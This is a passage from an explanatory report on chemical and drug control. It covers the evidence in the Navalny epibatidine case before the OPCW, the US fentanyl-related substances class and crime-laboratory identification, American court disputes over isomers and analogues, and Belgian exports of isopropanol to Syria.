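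The public evidence about the samples is weaker, however. The joint statement contains no laboratory data, and the Swedish government's version, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), adds only that national laboratories did the work. No OPCW team observed the sampling, and Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that the samples had to leave Russia in secret. Agreement among five countries' laboratories makes an analytical mistake unlikely, but it cannot replace a documented chain of custody.

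Russia denied the accusation. Its ambassador argued that the OPCW should not discuss it because toxins fall under the separate treaty on biological and toxin weapons. The OPCW's Director-General disagreed in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). He pointed out that Article II applies regardless of a chemical's origin, that Schedule 1 already includes two toxins, and that both treaties can cover the same act. The wording of the Convention plainly supports him.

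The five governments then formally asked the Council, under Article IX, to obtain an explanation from Russia. They filed the request on 5 March 2026, and the Council's chairperson forwarded it to Russia the same day, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). Russia replied on 13 March, and the Council kept the matter on its agenda. France followed up with another note in May. At the March session, Germany (2026) also accused Russia of running a second undeclared chemical weapons programme, alongside the one for Novichok agents. This accusation relies on the duty to declare every chemical weapon, since epibatidine itself is unlisted.

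The OPCW does not appear to have analysed the samples itself. The American advocacy group FDD (2026) urged the five governments to request a technical assistance visit to verify their claims, as Germany did in 2020. Governments have meanwhile acted on the national findings. The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions targeting chemical weapons as critical framework set to 2031* reports that in July 2026 the European Union imposed sanctions on six Russians over work on chemical weapons, including epibatidine.

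OPCW staff have since drafted a decision to set up a network of laboratories for analysing biological toxins. Britain backed the draft decision in October 2026, in the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The network could help the OPCW test a claim like this one more quickly, but a state would still have to ask for help, and the OPCW would still need samples whose origin it could vouch for.

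## Fentanyl-related substances in American crime laboratories

An American crime laboratory may find an unfamiliar chemical in an ordinary bag of seized powder. If the chemical is a close relative of the painkiller fentanyl, a class entry in federal drug law probably covers it, but a chemist still has to identify it. The chemist may have to do this with many other cases waiting, whereas the laboratories that looked for an equally unfamiliar nerve agent in Navalny's samples had about three weeks for one patient.

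### How the law defines the class

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid, 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, that doctors use to treat severe pain. The Controlled Substances Act, the main federal drug law, has five schedules, which are separate from those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Fentanyl is in Schedule II, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and an accepted medical use. Schedule I is stricter and covers drugs with no accepted medical use, which people may make or possess only for approved research.

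From 2015 to the start of February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) put new relatives of fentanyl in Schedule I one at a time. It added 17 this way and learned of at least 492 overdose deaths during its reviews, according to a DEA fact sheet. Traffickers could evade each new control by altering the molecule again. On 6 February 2018 the agency therefore issued a temporary order that put a whole class, "fentanyl-related substances", in Schedule I. It based the definition on a British one from 1986, according to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). After several extensions of the order, the U.S. Congress's *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act, made the listing permanent on 16 July 2025.

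The definition starts from the fentanyl molecule. At its centre is the piperidine ring, which has five carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom. That nitrogen holds a chain of two carbon atoms with a benzene ring at the end. On the opposite side of the piperidine ring is a second nitrogen atom, which holds another benzene ring (the aniline ring) and a group of three carbon atoms called propionyl. A chemical belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of five changes:

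1. Another single ring replaces the benzene ring at the end of the chain.
2. The chain or its benzene ring carries an extra group from a list that includes carbon groups, halogens such as fluorine, and nitro groups.
3. The piperidine ring carries an extra group from a slightly longer list, which adds esters and ethers.
4. Another aromatic ring, meaning one with the same kind of bonding as benzene, replaces the aniline ring. It may carry further groups of any kind.
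5. Another acyl group, the type of group to which propionyl belongs, replaces the propionyl.

Because the changes can be combined, the class is very large. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) describes it as finite but with thousands of members. But the legal definition sets no limit on the size of the new acyl group, so in principle the class has no upper bound. The entry also covers the members' salts and isomers, and any mixture containing any amount of one.

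A substance with its own entry elsewhere in the schedules does not belong to the class. By 2021 the DEA had listed by name 31 relatives of fentanyl that would otherwise have fitted the definition. It put 26 in Schedule I and the other five, which have medical uses, in Schedule II. One of the five is remifentanil, a painkiller used in surgery.

The Act allows the Attorney General to publish a list of known members, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if it is not listed. Absence from the list, as from the OPCW's database, is therefore weak evidence that a substance is not controlled.

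### From the evidence bag to the report

The February 2026 GAO report describes how laboratories do this work. GAO staff visited six federal laboratories, and visited or interviewed officials at 15 state and local ones, in the southwest, mid-Atlantic and southeast. They chose regions with many laboratories, and GAO warns that the sample does not represent the whole country.

When a seizure arrives, laboratory staff log and store it. An analyst later opens the bag, often in front of a witness, then weighs and photographs the contents. The analyst runs screening tests and then confirmatory tests, interprets the data and writes a report.

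Suppose screening suggests an opioid, and the gas chromatograph separates out a component that matches nothing in the laboratory's records. Relatives of fentanyl tend to break up in similar ways in a mass spectrometer, so the chemist can compare the fragments with those of fentanyl. A fluorine atom in place of a hydrogen atom makes a fragment 18 mass units heavier. The chemist can often tell which part of the molecule holds the fluorine by checking which fragments are heavier and which are unchanged. If the fluorine is on the aniline ring, the fourth change applies, because a benzene ring with a fluorine atom is still an aromatic ring.

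The masses do not show where on the ring the fluorine is. In ortho-fluorofentanyl, it is next to the point where the ring joins the rest of the molecule, and in para-fluorofentanyl, it is opposite that point. Both compounds have the formula C22H27FN2O, so the standard instrument, gas chromatography with mass spectrometry, can fail to distinguish them. University researchers have spent three to four years working on software that uses data from that instrument to tell such isomers apart. They told GAO it would take another three to five years for the software to become part of the programs crime laboratories already use.

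### When there is no reference standard

The chemist now has a likely structure but needs a reference standard to confirm it, and for a new drug there may not be one.

The laboratory can ask for help in the meantime. A DEA regional laboratory sends samples it cannot identify to the agency's Special Testing and Research Laboratory, which can work out an unknown structure by nuclear magnetic resonance. Officials at nine of the 15 state and local laboratories said that a state working group or personal contacts were among the first sources of help they turned to. Although a colleague may recognise the drug at once, the laboratory still has to wait to confirm its identity.

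A manufacturer cannot make a reference standard for a new drug until someone has determined the drug's structure. The first laboratories to encounter the drug may therefore have to wait for both steps, which can take up to a few months. They then have to buy the standard and measure it on their own instruments. A laboratory that wants to show which fluorofentanyl isomer it has may need a standard for each possible position of the fluorine, which adds to the expense.

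Only a few companies in the United States sell these standards, and GAO gives no prices for them. Officials at almost half of the state and local laboratories reported difficulty obtaining them.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, has provided kits to help laboratories. Its Opioid Certified Reference Material Kit contained 22 fentanyl-related compounds, according to Hart, Bynum and colleagues in *A pilot PT scheme for external assessment of laboratory performance in testing*. Cayman Chemical made another kit under a CDC contract, with standards for several relatives of fentanyl and other emerging drugs. Approved laboratories received it free. The contract expired in September 2024, and GAO found that the CDC had not renewed it.

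Although 22 compounds are a tiny share of the class, laboratories encounter few of its members. The DEA found only 27 in laboratory reports from 2017 to 2019, so a kit could cover much of the casework if someone kept paying to update it.

Laboratories make mistakes even with the right standards. Hart and colleagues added compounds from the CDC's kit to urine, plasma and blood and sent the samples to laboratories. In the first round, in 2020, ten public health laboratories found the added drug in 106 of 111 tests. They also reported 31 compounds that nobody had deliberately added. One laboratory reported para-fluorofentanyl in six samples that should not have contained it.

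The usual cause was contamination, or residue left in the instrument by one sample and detected in the next. Traces in the standards explained four of the 31. The total fell to four in the second round, and none came from the six laboratories that had made such reports before. These error rates may not apply to seized powders, which usually contain much more of the drug than blood does, but residue in an instrument can also cause errors in crime laboratories.

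### How long a new method takes

A laboratory also needs a method, a written procedure for running the instrument and reading the results. Before using a new method for casework, the laboratory has to validate it by proving that it works reliably for its purpose. A laboratory that adopts a method from elsewhere has to verify that it also works on its own equipment.

The time chemists need to adapt their testing methods varies widely. According to GAO, they can make some small adjustments in minutes. The Postal Inspection Service took several days to develop a way to separate the opioid carfentanil from a plastics additive that dealers had mixed with it. A local laboratory took a month to develop and introduce a method that distinguishes the drug PCP from a closely related substance.

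The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, took four months to develop a rapid screening method and another year to validate it. The method uses a newer kind of mass spectrometer that needs very little sample preparation, so its timetable is a better guide to introducing a new technique than to adding one more drug to an existing test. Both kinds of work take chemists away from casework, and officials at two local laboratories said they lacked people with the time or skills to develop methods.

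A shared method should save some of this effort. In December 2024 the DEA released a method that uses the standard instrument to separate and identify over 300 substances in 15 minutes. GAO studied 21 laboratories and asked officials at the 19 outside the DEA about the method. Of the 18 laboratories where officials answered, those at nine had not heard of it, those at six did not want it, and those at three were interested.

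The nine cases may be due more to timing than to poor communication, because the DEA was still presenting the method at conferences during GAO's study. The six refusals are harder to explain that way. Officials cited their laboratories' particular needs, or the number of procedures they would have to change. One of the method's main benefits is making different laboratories' results easier to compare, which helps people who track drugs nationally, but each laboratory has to do the work of switching.

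### Whether the class saves work

The class can save a laboratory a lot of work on isomers of a familiar drug. Fluorine anywhere on the aniline ring fits the fourth change, so a chemist who cannot tell ortho-fluorofentanyl from para-fluorofentanyl can still conclude that the sample contains a Schedule I drug. This holds even if one of the isomers has its own entry, as long as that entry is also in Schedule I.

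The class also removes the need to test what a drug does to the body. Without the class, prosecutors would have to use the law on analogues and prove several things about a substance's structure and effects in each case. DEA officials told GAO in 2021 that they left effects out of the definition for this reason. If the definition included effects, nobody would know whether a new substance was illegal until someone had studied it.

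A substance's exact identity still matters when a close relative is in a different schedule. Carfentanil, which is about 100 times as potent as fentanyl, is fentanyl with an ester on the piperidine ring. It would fit the third change, but it has its own entry in Schedule II. A chemist therefore has to rule out carfentanil and the other exceptions. A different schedule can mean different charges and penalties, so defence lawyers have a reason to question the identification in court.

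The class entry can create work for a laboratory that receives a completely new relative of fentanyl. If the law had only named entries, a chemist who found no match could often report that no entry covered the substance and move on. Under the class entry, the substance is probably illegal, so the laboratory has a reason to keep investigating it even though no reference standard exists and nobody may have described it before. The laboratory still has to wait for a standard, although police and prosecutors don't have to wait for the DEA to list the drug.

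GAO's interviews do not show which effect is larger. The saving probably matters more when a few familiar drugs and their isomers dominate the market, and the extra work when new ones appear often. The DEA has continued to deal with individual members of the class, which gives chemists named entries to look up. Two months after the HALT Fentanyl Act, DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025) addressed the placement of seven fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I.

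### Members with little or no opioid effect

The definition is based on the assumption that chemicals with similar structures have similar effects. This is often true of opioids, but there are well-known exceptions, such as naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose but closely resembles the painkiller oxycodone in structure.

The first federal results supported the assumption. By March 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services had evaluated 15 members of the class at the DEA's request, and all of them acted as opioids and had a high potential for abuse. However, the DEA had learned of these substances through forensic laboratories. Traffickers have little reason to keep selling a drug that has no effect, so active members were more likely to be in the sample. The result is therefore weak evidence about the thousands of members that nobody has tested.

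Later evidence was less clear-cut. In *The Overdose Crisis*, Throckmorton (2021) told Congress, on behalf of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which carries out these evaluations, that data on effects and harms existed for fewer than 30 members of the class. He said some of those tested did not activate the mu-opioid receptor, the presumed route to opioid-related harm, but did not name them or say how many there were. The FDA had concluded that it could not make a scientific finding about the whole class, partly because of these exceptions and partly because the class was so large.

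The DEA already knew of two inactive relatives of fentanyl when it wrote the definition. It had temporarily controlled benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl in 1985 because of their structures, and released them in 1986 because there was no evidence that people would abuse them. Both have a chain on the piperidine ring that is one carbon atom shorter than fentanyl's. Shortening the chain is not one of the five changes, so neither belongs to the class. In 2020 the DEA controlled benzylfentanyl again under different rules, as a precursor of fentanyl.

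Federal agencies had proposed a quick way to remove other inactive members from the class. Under the plan that Throckmorton described, the Justice Department would have had 90 days to remove a substance once health officials found that its potential for abuse was lower than that of drugs in the least restrictive schedule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the HALT Fentanyl Act contains no such process. The DEA can still remove a substance through its ordinary procedure, and Congress can do so by law. Until one of them acts, a person can face prosecution over a member of the class that has no opioid effect, even when the laboratory has identified it correctly.

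Health officials told GAO in 2021 that adding effects to the definition would reduce this problem. Congress had done something similar in 2012 for synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the main active ingredient of cannabis. A chemical belongs to that class only if it has a listed type of structure and acts on the cannabinoid receptor. Such a definition can exclude inactive chemicals, but a mass spectrometer cannot measure a drug's effect on a receptor, so each new chemical needs a separate experiment. The structural definition is much easier for a crime laboratory to apply, but much of the harm from its mistakes falls on defendants and on researchers who might find a medical use for a chemical in the class.

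The Act makes research easier. Scientists already registered for Schedule I or II drugs can start certain federally funded studies 30 days after notifying the authorities, and they can make small amounts of a drug for their research without a separate manufacturing registration. This could help them discover more inactive members of the class, though removing each one from Schedule I would still require the ordinary procedure or a new law.

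### Nitazenes and the opioids that followed

After the 2018 order, relatives of fentanyl became less common on the American market, and manufacturers turned to opioids with different structures, according to an essay by forensic practitioners for the National Institute of Justice. The order may not have been the only cause, since China introduced its own controls on the class in May 2019. GAO found in 2021 that police encounters with fentanyl relatives that were not individually scheduled had fallen, but it did not establish why.

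The new opioids include the nitazenes, whose core is a pair of fused rings called benzimidazole. None of the five changes turns fentanyl into a nitazene, so the class does not cover nitazenes. A new nitazene is illegal only if another entry covers it or prosecutors can treat it as an analogue.

Chemists' experience with fentanyl is also much less useful for nitazenes. They had learned how relatives of fentanyl break up, so they could concentrate on finding the small change in each new one. DEA officials told GAO that updating a method for a new relative of a known drug is generally faster than developing one for a new kind of chemical, mainly because of validation.

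Some nitazenes also take more than 30 minutes to analyse on the standard instrument, compared with 15 minutes for a run of the DEA's shared method. At that rate, one instrument can complete fewer than 16 runs in an eight-hour day. One local laboratory has recently started screening for nitazenes with a faster type of mass spectrometer, which takes a few minutes.

According to the essay for the National Institute of Justice, a new synthetic opioid may be common for only three to six months, while six to nine months is a very short time to develop, validate and introduce a test. These are practitioners' estimates, not study results, but they suggest that some laboratories will finish a test after the drug has largely disappeared.

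By 2026 a newer family of opioids, the orphines, had appeared alongside the nitazenes. The fentanyl class covers neither family. Krotulski, Ellefsen and colleagues (2026), in *Recommended Scope for NPS Testing in the United States*, list the new psychoactive substances (NPS) that they advise toxicology laboratories to test for. The list's 13 opioid entries are six orphines, four nitazenes and three relatives of fentanyl.

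| Family | Strongly recommended | Recommended | Worth considering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives of fentanyl | Carfentanil; fluorofentanyls | Methylfentanyls | None |
| Nitazenes | Metonitazene; N-pyrrolidino protonitazene | Protonitazene; N-pyrrolidino metonitazene | None |
| Orphines | Cychlorphine | 5,6-dichloro desmethylchlorphine | Spirochlorphine; 5,6-dichloro brorphine; 5-chloro desmethylchlorphine; chlorphine |

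The list treats the ortho, meta and para forms of fluorofentanyl as one entry. This grouping is practical advice for toxicologists and does not settle what a court would need. The suggested reporting limit for all four nitazenes is below one nanogram (a billionth of a gram) per millilitre, compared with one to ten for the fluorofentanyls. A laboratory may therefore need a more sensitive method for blood samples as well as new standards.

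The recommendations show what laboratories should look for but give no figures on how often they find it. The Center Square reports that the DEA has also warned the public that dealers are mixing fentanyl with nitazenes and cychlorphine, again without figures. Any national count would probably be too low. CDC officials told GAO that many local laboratories test only for known drugs or take time to add new ones. Some also omit substances that federal drug law does not control from their reports.

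Laboratories can find missed drugs by keeping the raw data from old cases and searching it again when chemists identify a new substance. The Center for Forensic Science Research and Education, a nonprofit laboratory that helped produce the 2026 recommendations, does this and also tests samples for almost 1,000 drugs. Such a search can show when a drug first appeared, if the original test was broad enough to record it.

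## American court disputes over isomers and analogues

A court can struggle to decide whether a drug is illegal even when a laboratory has identified it with certainty. Two rules of American federal law can cause this problem because their wording is looser than the definition of the fentanyl class. One extends a listed drug's entry to certain isomers. The other, the Analogue Act of 1986, treats an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if it is "substantially similar" to a listed one and someone intends it for human consumption.

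Appeals in such cases go to regional courts called circuits. The Eleventh Circuit covers Florida, the Fourth covers Virginia and the Ninth covers Nevada, and they have not always agreed.

### Ethylone and the meaning of "positional isomer"

Between January and May 2015, Jason Phifer of DeLand, Florida, ordered about 5.25 kilograms of ethylone, a drug that dealers sell as "Molly", from a supplier in China, according to *DeLand Man Convicted Of Possessing Ethylone With Intent To Distribute* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Florida, 2016). No schedule listed ethylone by name, but in March 2014 the DEA had temporarily put a related drug, butylone, in Schedule I together with its "optical, positional, and geometric isomers". Phifer admitted that he had the ethylone, and his only defence was that it is not a positional isomer of butylone.

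Butylone and ethylone have the same formula, C12H15NO3, but differ in where one carbon atom sits. Each has a carbon chain with a nitrogen atom attached. Butylone has four carbons in the chain and one in the group on the nitrogen, while ethylone has three in the chain and two in the group.

The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Jason Alexander Phifer* (2018) compares two definitions of "positional isomer". The DEA's definition requires the same formula, the same core and the same functional groups (the groupings of atoms that largely determine how a chemical reacts), but lets those groups attach anywhere on the core. Both sides agreed that ethylone is a positional isomer of butylone under this definition. Phifer's expert, the chemistry professor Gregory Dudley, used the definition in a common university textbook, which also requires the same carbon skeleton. Butylone has a chain of four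 carbon atoms and ethylone has a chain of three, so under the textbook definition they are skeletal isomers, not positional ones.

The case therefore depended on whose definition applied. The DEA had written its own because, as it admitted at the time, scientists had no universal definition. But the regulation introduced the DEA's definition with the words "As used in § 1308.11(d)". That paragraph lists permanently controlled hallucinogens, and butylone was then in paragraph (h), which lists temporary controls. The trial judge told the jury to use the DEA's definition anyway. He also declined to hear a government expert who would have testified that it matched another accepted scientific definition. The jury convicted.

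On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit found that the regulation could be read either way. American courts often accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation, and the DEA's website had listed ethylone as a positional isomer of butylone before Phifer's arrest. The court accepted that the government would have won under this kind of deference, but held that it does not apply in criminal cases. In those cases, the rule of lenity resolves doubts about an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, because people need fair warning of what is a crime.

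The court set aside the conviction and told the trial judge to hold a hearing, identify every definition of "positional isomer" that scientists generally accept, and give them all to the jury. The jury could convict only if ethylone met every one. In practice, the narrowest accepted definition would decide the case, so Phifer would win if he could show that the textbook's definition was generally accepted. Judge Jordan, who agreed with the result, found several more definitions in his own reading and thought the jury might receive a handful.

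The DEA could have avoided this dispute by rewording one line of its regulation, or by temporarily listing ethylone by name, which takes about 30 days. By the time of the ruling, the agency had moved butylone to the permanent list, where the DEA's definition of an isomer clearly applies, so the gap mattered only for conduct before March 2017.

A Nevada case over the same drug ended differently. The Ninth Circuit upheld a conviction for selling ethylone and possessing more than 446 grams of it for sale, and refused to apply the rule of lenity, according to Justia's *United States v. Kelly* (2017). Kelly had pleaded guilty and never disputed that ethylone is a positional isomer of butylone, so the two cases conflict less than their outcomes suggest.

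### Why "substantially similar" has no agreed measurement

The Analogue Act lists three criteria for an analogue: its structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II, its effect on the nervous system is similar or greater, or the seller claims or intends such an effect. The punctuation suggests that any one of these is enough, but most courts require the first and at least one of the other two. The Act does not specify how to measure similarity.

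In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado dismissed charges of distributing alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET). The drug company Upjohn had sold AET as an antidepressant in 1961 and withdrawn it within a year because of a blood disorder. The defendants argued that the definition of an analogue was unconstitutionally vague. Judge Babcock agreed that, as applied to AET, it gave neither fair warning nor effective protection against arbitrary enforcement.

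Comparing AET with DMT, a listed hallucinogen, shows the difficulty. They are isomers, with the formula C12H16N2. Both have a pair of fused rings called indole, attached to a chain of two carbon atoms that ends in a nitrogen atom. DMT has two one-carbon groups on that nitrogen, while AET instead has one two-carbon group on the carbon next to the nitrogen.

One chemist might overlay the two drawings, leaving out the hydrogen atoms as chemists usually do, and find that 12 of the 14 atoms in each molecule coincide. Another might look first at the nitrogen, which is often important to how such drugs react and bind. It carries two hydrogen atoms in AET and none in DMT, so chemists put the two in different classes of amine. Both chemists describe the molecules correctly but disagree about which difference matters, and the Act gives them no way to settle it.

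A numerical score would make the comparison repeatable. A common one, the Tanimoto coefficient, divides the number of features that two molecules share by the number found in at least one of them. If the features are the atoms in the drawings, DMT and AET share 12 out of 16, or 75%. With a fixed method and a cut-off in the law, a seller could work out whether a chemical counted as similar before selling it.

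But someone would have to choose the features, and real programs usually compare small fragments of a molecule, which gives different scores from counting atoms. The cut-off would be arbitrary, and traffickers could design drugs to fall just below it. A simple score also counts every atom equally, although changing one atom can stop a drug from working while replacing a large part may hardly affect it. The Second Circuit made a similar point in *United States v. Roberts* (2004). The two substances in that case differed by only two atoms, but the judges refused to accept that such a small difference would always prove similarity.

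Other courts have been less troubled than Judge Babcock. The trial judge in *United States v. McFadden* cited with approval an appeal court's view that a reasonable layperson could compare two chemical diagrams and decide intelligently whether the structures were similar. This seems too optimistic, because a layperson can see where two diagrams differ but cannot tell from them how much each difference matters. Experts still compare diagrams too, and when a defendant named Larson challenged this method, the Fourth Circuit noted that he could not cite any decision that rejected it as unreliable.

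The DEA soon removed the doubt about AET itself. It moved to control the drug temporarily in 1993, citing effects similar to those of DMT and other drugs, and a rule by the DEA (1994) made the control permanent. In *United States v. Klecker* (2002), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, the government alleged that another drug, AMT, was illegal as an analogue of AET.

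### The DEA chemist who disagreed

Benjamin Galecki and Charles Burton Ritchie ran Zencense, a Florida company that made "spice", smokable plant material treated with a synthetic cannabinoid. In 2012 the company used XLR-11, which the DEA did not list until May 2013. Prosecutors in Virginia and Nevada brought separate cases against the two men, claiming that XLR-11 was an analogue of JWH-018, which had been in Schedule I since March 2011.

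At the Nevada trial, the government's chemist, Gregory Endres, compared the two molecules part by part. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Galecki* (2023) summarises his evidence.

| Part | JWH-018 | XLR-11 | Endres's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Acylindole | Acylindole | Exactly the same |
| Tail | Chain of five carbon atoms | The same chain with a fluorine atom | Not a significant change |
| Attached group | Naphthyl, a pair of flat aromatic rings | Tetramethylcyclopropyl, a ring of three carbon atoms with four methyl groups | Not significant, because the drug can bind to its receptor without an aromatic group |

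The core and the carbon chain of the tail contain 16 atoms, again leaving out hydrogen. That is two-thirds of the atoms in XLR-11, which a prosecutor could present as a large overlap. If only those atoms count as shared, the Tanimoto score is 16 out of 34, or 47%, and a defence lawyer could point out that this is less than half. At the Virginia trial, two chemistry professors testified for the defence that the structures were not substantially similar.

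Arthur Berrier, a senior research chemist in the DEA's forensic office, agreed with them. In spring 2012 the DEA section that decides whether drugs are analogues had asked him to compare JWH-018 with UR-144, which is XLR-11 without the fluorine. He concluded that their structures were not substantially similar, but the section later decided that they were. The experts in the Virginia case treated UR-144 and XLR-11 as indistinguishable, so his opinion was directly relevant to the charges.

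The government refused to let Berrier testify there, arguing that his opinion was part of the agency's confidential deliberations. The first jury could not reach a verdict. The second told the judge that it was "basically hung" on substantial similarity, but convicted after he urged it to keep trying. In *US v. Charles Ritchie* (2018), the Fourth Circuit set aside the convictions because the government had already disclosed Berrier's opinion in other cases, and anyone could read it online.

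The trial judge then ruled that Berrier would only have repeated what the two professors said. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit disagreed and ordered a new trial. Prosecutors had called the professors "hired guns" because the defence paid them, but could not have said this about Berrier, a government chemist who had formed his view as part of his job. Berrier could also have shown the jury that the DEA's own scientists disagreed.

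The Ninth Circuit (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in a case against a man named Way, over the same cannabinoid under another name. It agreed with the trial judge that disagreement inside the DEA was irrelevant because the jury would decide whether the drug was an analogue. The Fourth Circuit's view is more convincing, since a jury deciding a question of chemistry can hardly ignore that a qualified government chemist reached a different answer. Agency scientists may write less frankly if defence lawyers can later call them as witnesses, but in Berrier's case the opinion was already public.

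A jury in Nevada convicted Galecki and Ritchie over XLR-11, and the judge sentenced each to 20 years. They argued that the Act was too vague, and the Ninth Circuit responded by describing one way to prove that two drugs have a similar structure. The drugs must share a significant core, and their remaining differences must not materially change the drug's relevant characteristics. The government's experts had testified that the new group did not prevent binding and that the fluorine helped the drug stay in the body longer. The judges found this testimony sufficient and did not rule out other methods in other cases.

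This test shows chemists which differences matter, but it makes the structural comparison depend partly on the drug's effect in the body. The Act treats effect as a separate requirement, so evidence about effect now helps to prove both the structural requirement and the effect requirement. The court considered this overlap helpful because a small structural change that greatly altered a drug's effect would take the drug outside the definition.

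The same jury acquitted both men over another cannabinoid, AM-2201, which is JWH-018 with one fluorine atom added to the tail. AM-2201 is structurally much closer to JWH-018 than XLR-11 is. Juries do not explain their verdicts, and this one may have doubted what the men knew rather than the chemistry.

### What the defendant has to know

Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", mixtures of synthetic stimulants, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. A chemist and a pharmacologist from the DEA testified that two of the stimulants, 4-MEC and MDPV, resembled a listed drug in structure and effect, according to Midpage's *United States v. Stephen McFadden* (2014). McFadden argued that he did not know he was selling regulated analogues.

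In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors in analogue cases must prove what the defendant knew about the substance (SCOTUSblog, *McFadden v. United States*, 2015). They can show either that he knew it was controlled, even if he did not know its identity, or that he knew the specific substance and the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the error in the instructions to McFadden's jury had been harmless (Supreme Court, 2015).

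The second way is awkward when chemists disagree, because one of those features is a substantially similar structure. Prosecutors relied on this second way against Galecki and Ritchie in Virginia. The men's lawyer had consulted several chemists who thought XLR-11 was not similar to JWH-018. The Fourth Circuit held that the lawyer's evidence could help show what the two men believed, provided he had told them before the first shipment in the charges. An expert's doubt can therefore help a defendant even if the jury decides the expert was wrong about the chemistry.

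The first way does not depend on the chemistry, and the Ninth Circuit relied on it in 2023. Zencense labelled its spice as potpourri "not for human consumption" but charged more than 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri. It kept secret stores in case of police seizures, imported XLR-11 under false labels, and switched cannabinoids as the DEA listed each one. A sales employee testified that "we were just staying one step ahead of legality". Someone who believed the current product was still legal could also have said this, and she said the two men had told her it was. The judges nevertheless thought a reasonable jury could infer guilty knowledge from the evidence as a whole.

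### Who carries the burden, and whom a ruling binds

In a drug prosecution, unlike a customs dispute, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the substance belongs to the class. The judge decides what a term such as "positional isomer" means, and the jury decides whether the substance fits that definition. A defence expert therefore only has to raise a reasonable doubt about whether the drug belongs to the class.

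This advantage mostly disappears after a conviction. An appeal court views the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and asks whether any rational jury could have convicted. A credible government expert is often enough to meet that standard, even if equally qualified chemists testified for the defence.

A jury's finding that XLR-11 is an analogue does not bind the jury in another defendant's trial, which may hear different experts and decide differently. An appeals court's published rulings on the law bind trial courts in its own circuit, but not courts in other circuits. *Forbes* has even less force, because a trial court decided it. Only the Supreme Court's ruling on knowledge applies in every federal court.

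The DEA can settle a drug's status nationally by listing it by name, as it did with AET and XLR-11. But a new listing does not apply to earlier sales, so even years after XLR-11 was added to Schedule I, prosecutors at a trial in Nevada had to prove that it was an analogue.

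## Controlled chemicals at the border

A customs officer may have minutes to decide whether a container can leave the country, far less than the days a jury can spend deciding whether a drug resembles a listed one. Between May 2014 and December 2016, Belgian companies sent 24 shipments of industrial chemicals to Syria and Lebanon without the licences that European Union sanctions required. The shipments included isopropanol, a common solvent that is also a precursor of the nerve agent sarin. Belgian customs noticed the missing licences only after the goods had left.

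### The Belgian shipments to Syria

Isopropanol, or rubbing alcohol, thins paint and disinfects skin. It is not in the Schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the European Union has not banned its export outright. In July 2013 the Union began requiring a licence to export isopropanol of 95% purity or more to Syria, according to a government statement in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Integraal Verslag* (2018). Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) dates the requirement to September 2013. Both dates are before the first of the 24 shipments.

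The court summons listed 165 tonnes of isopropanol, of which 96 went to Syria and 69 to Lebanon. It also listed 219 tonnes of acetone, 77 of methanol and 21 of dichloromethane. The wholesaler, AAE Chemie Trading, confirmed that it had sent isopropanol of at least 95% purity to Syria. That isopropanol therefore clearly belonged to the controlled class, and no laboratory had to identify it.

Officials gave two different accounts of the paperwork. The government told parliament that the companies had falsely declared the goods as needing no licence. A finance ministry spokeswoman said they had not listed isopropanol on the shipping documents, according to The New Arab's *Belgian firms face prosecution over chemical exports Syria*. An officer could have caught a false licence declaration by checking the chemical and the destination against the sanctions rules, but would have needed other documents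 or a test of the liquid to detect unlisted isopropanol.

Trade statistics make the government's account more likely for at least some of the shipments. Journalists first noticed the exports in a United Nations database, where Belgium had reported sending propanol or isopropanol to Syria. Such figures normally come from customs declarations, so some declarations probably carried the right code.

The companies said they had not known they needed licences. They had supplied private customers in Syria for over a decade, and they argued that TARBEL, the customs database of legal obligations, was out of date. If so, customs may have relied on the same faulty information as the companies. The companies also said that customs had scanned every shipment to Syria and never refused one. A scan can show drums of liquid but not which liquid they hold, so this is weak evidence that customs knowingly approved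 the isopropanol.

Responsibility was also divided between Belgium's three regions, which grant export licences, and the federal customs service, which checks shipments. Customs chooses which shipments to check by risk analysis, based partly on information from the licensing authorities. Those authorities have little to pass on about a particular shipment if the exporter never applies for a licence. Wallonia and Brussels had received no applications for isopropanol since 2013. Flanders, where the companies were based, refused a licence in October 2016 for €1.93 million of other chemicals bound for Syria, so an application for isopropanol would probably have failed too.

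Several members of parliament pointed out that this division does not explain why a declaration of chemicals for Syria raised no alarm. The finance minister, Johan Van Overtveldt, did not believe at the time that customs had made mistakes, according to VRT News' *Flemish companies exported chemicals to Syria*. The investigation appears to have begun with the Dutch authorities, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Belgian firms prosecuted over Syria chemical exports*. If so, Belgium's own border checks did not uncover the shipments even afterwards.

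Customs offered AAE Chemie a settlement over the first part of the investigation, but the company did not accept it. In February 2019, Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), a law firm's note based on press coverage, reported that a court in Antwerp had convicted AAE Chemie and two firms that had handled its exports, Anex Customs and Danmar Logistics. Their fines ranged from €75,000 to €500,000, but only €200,000 of the total took effect. AAE Chemie's manager received a four-month suspended sentence, and a manager of the other two firms received a 12-month prison sentence.

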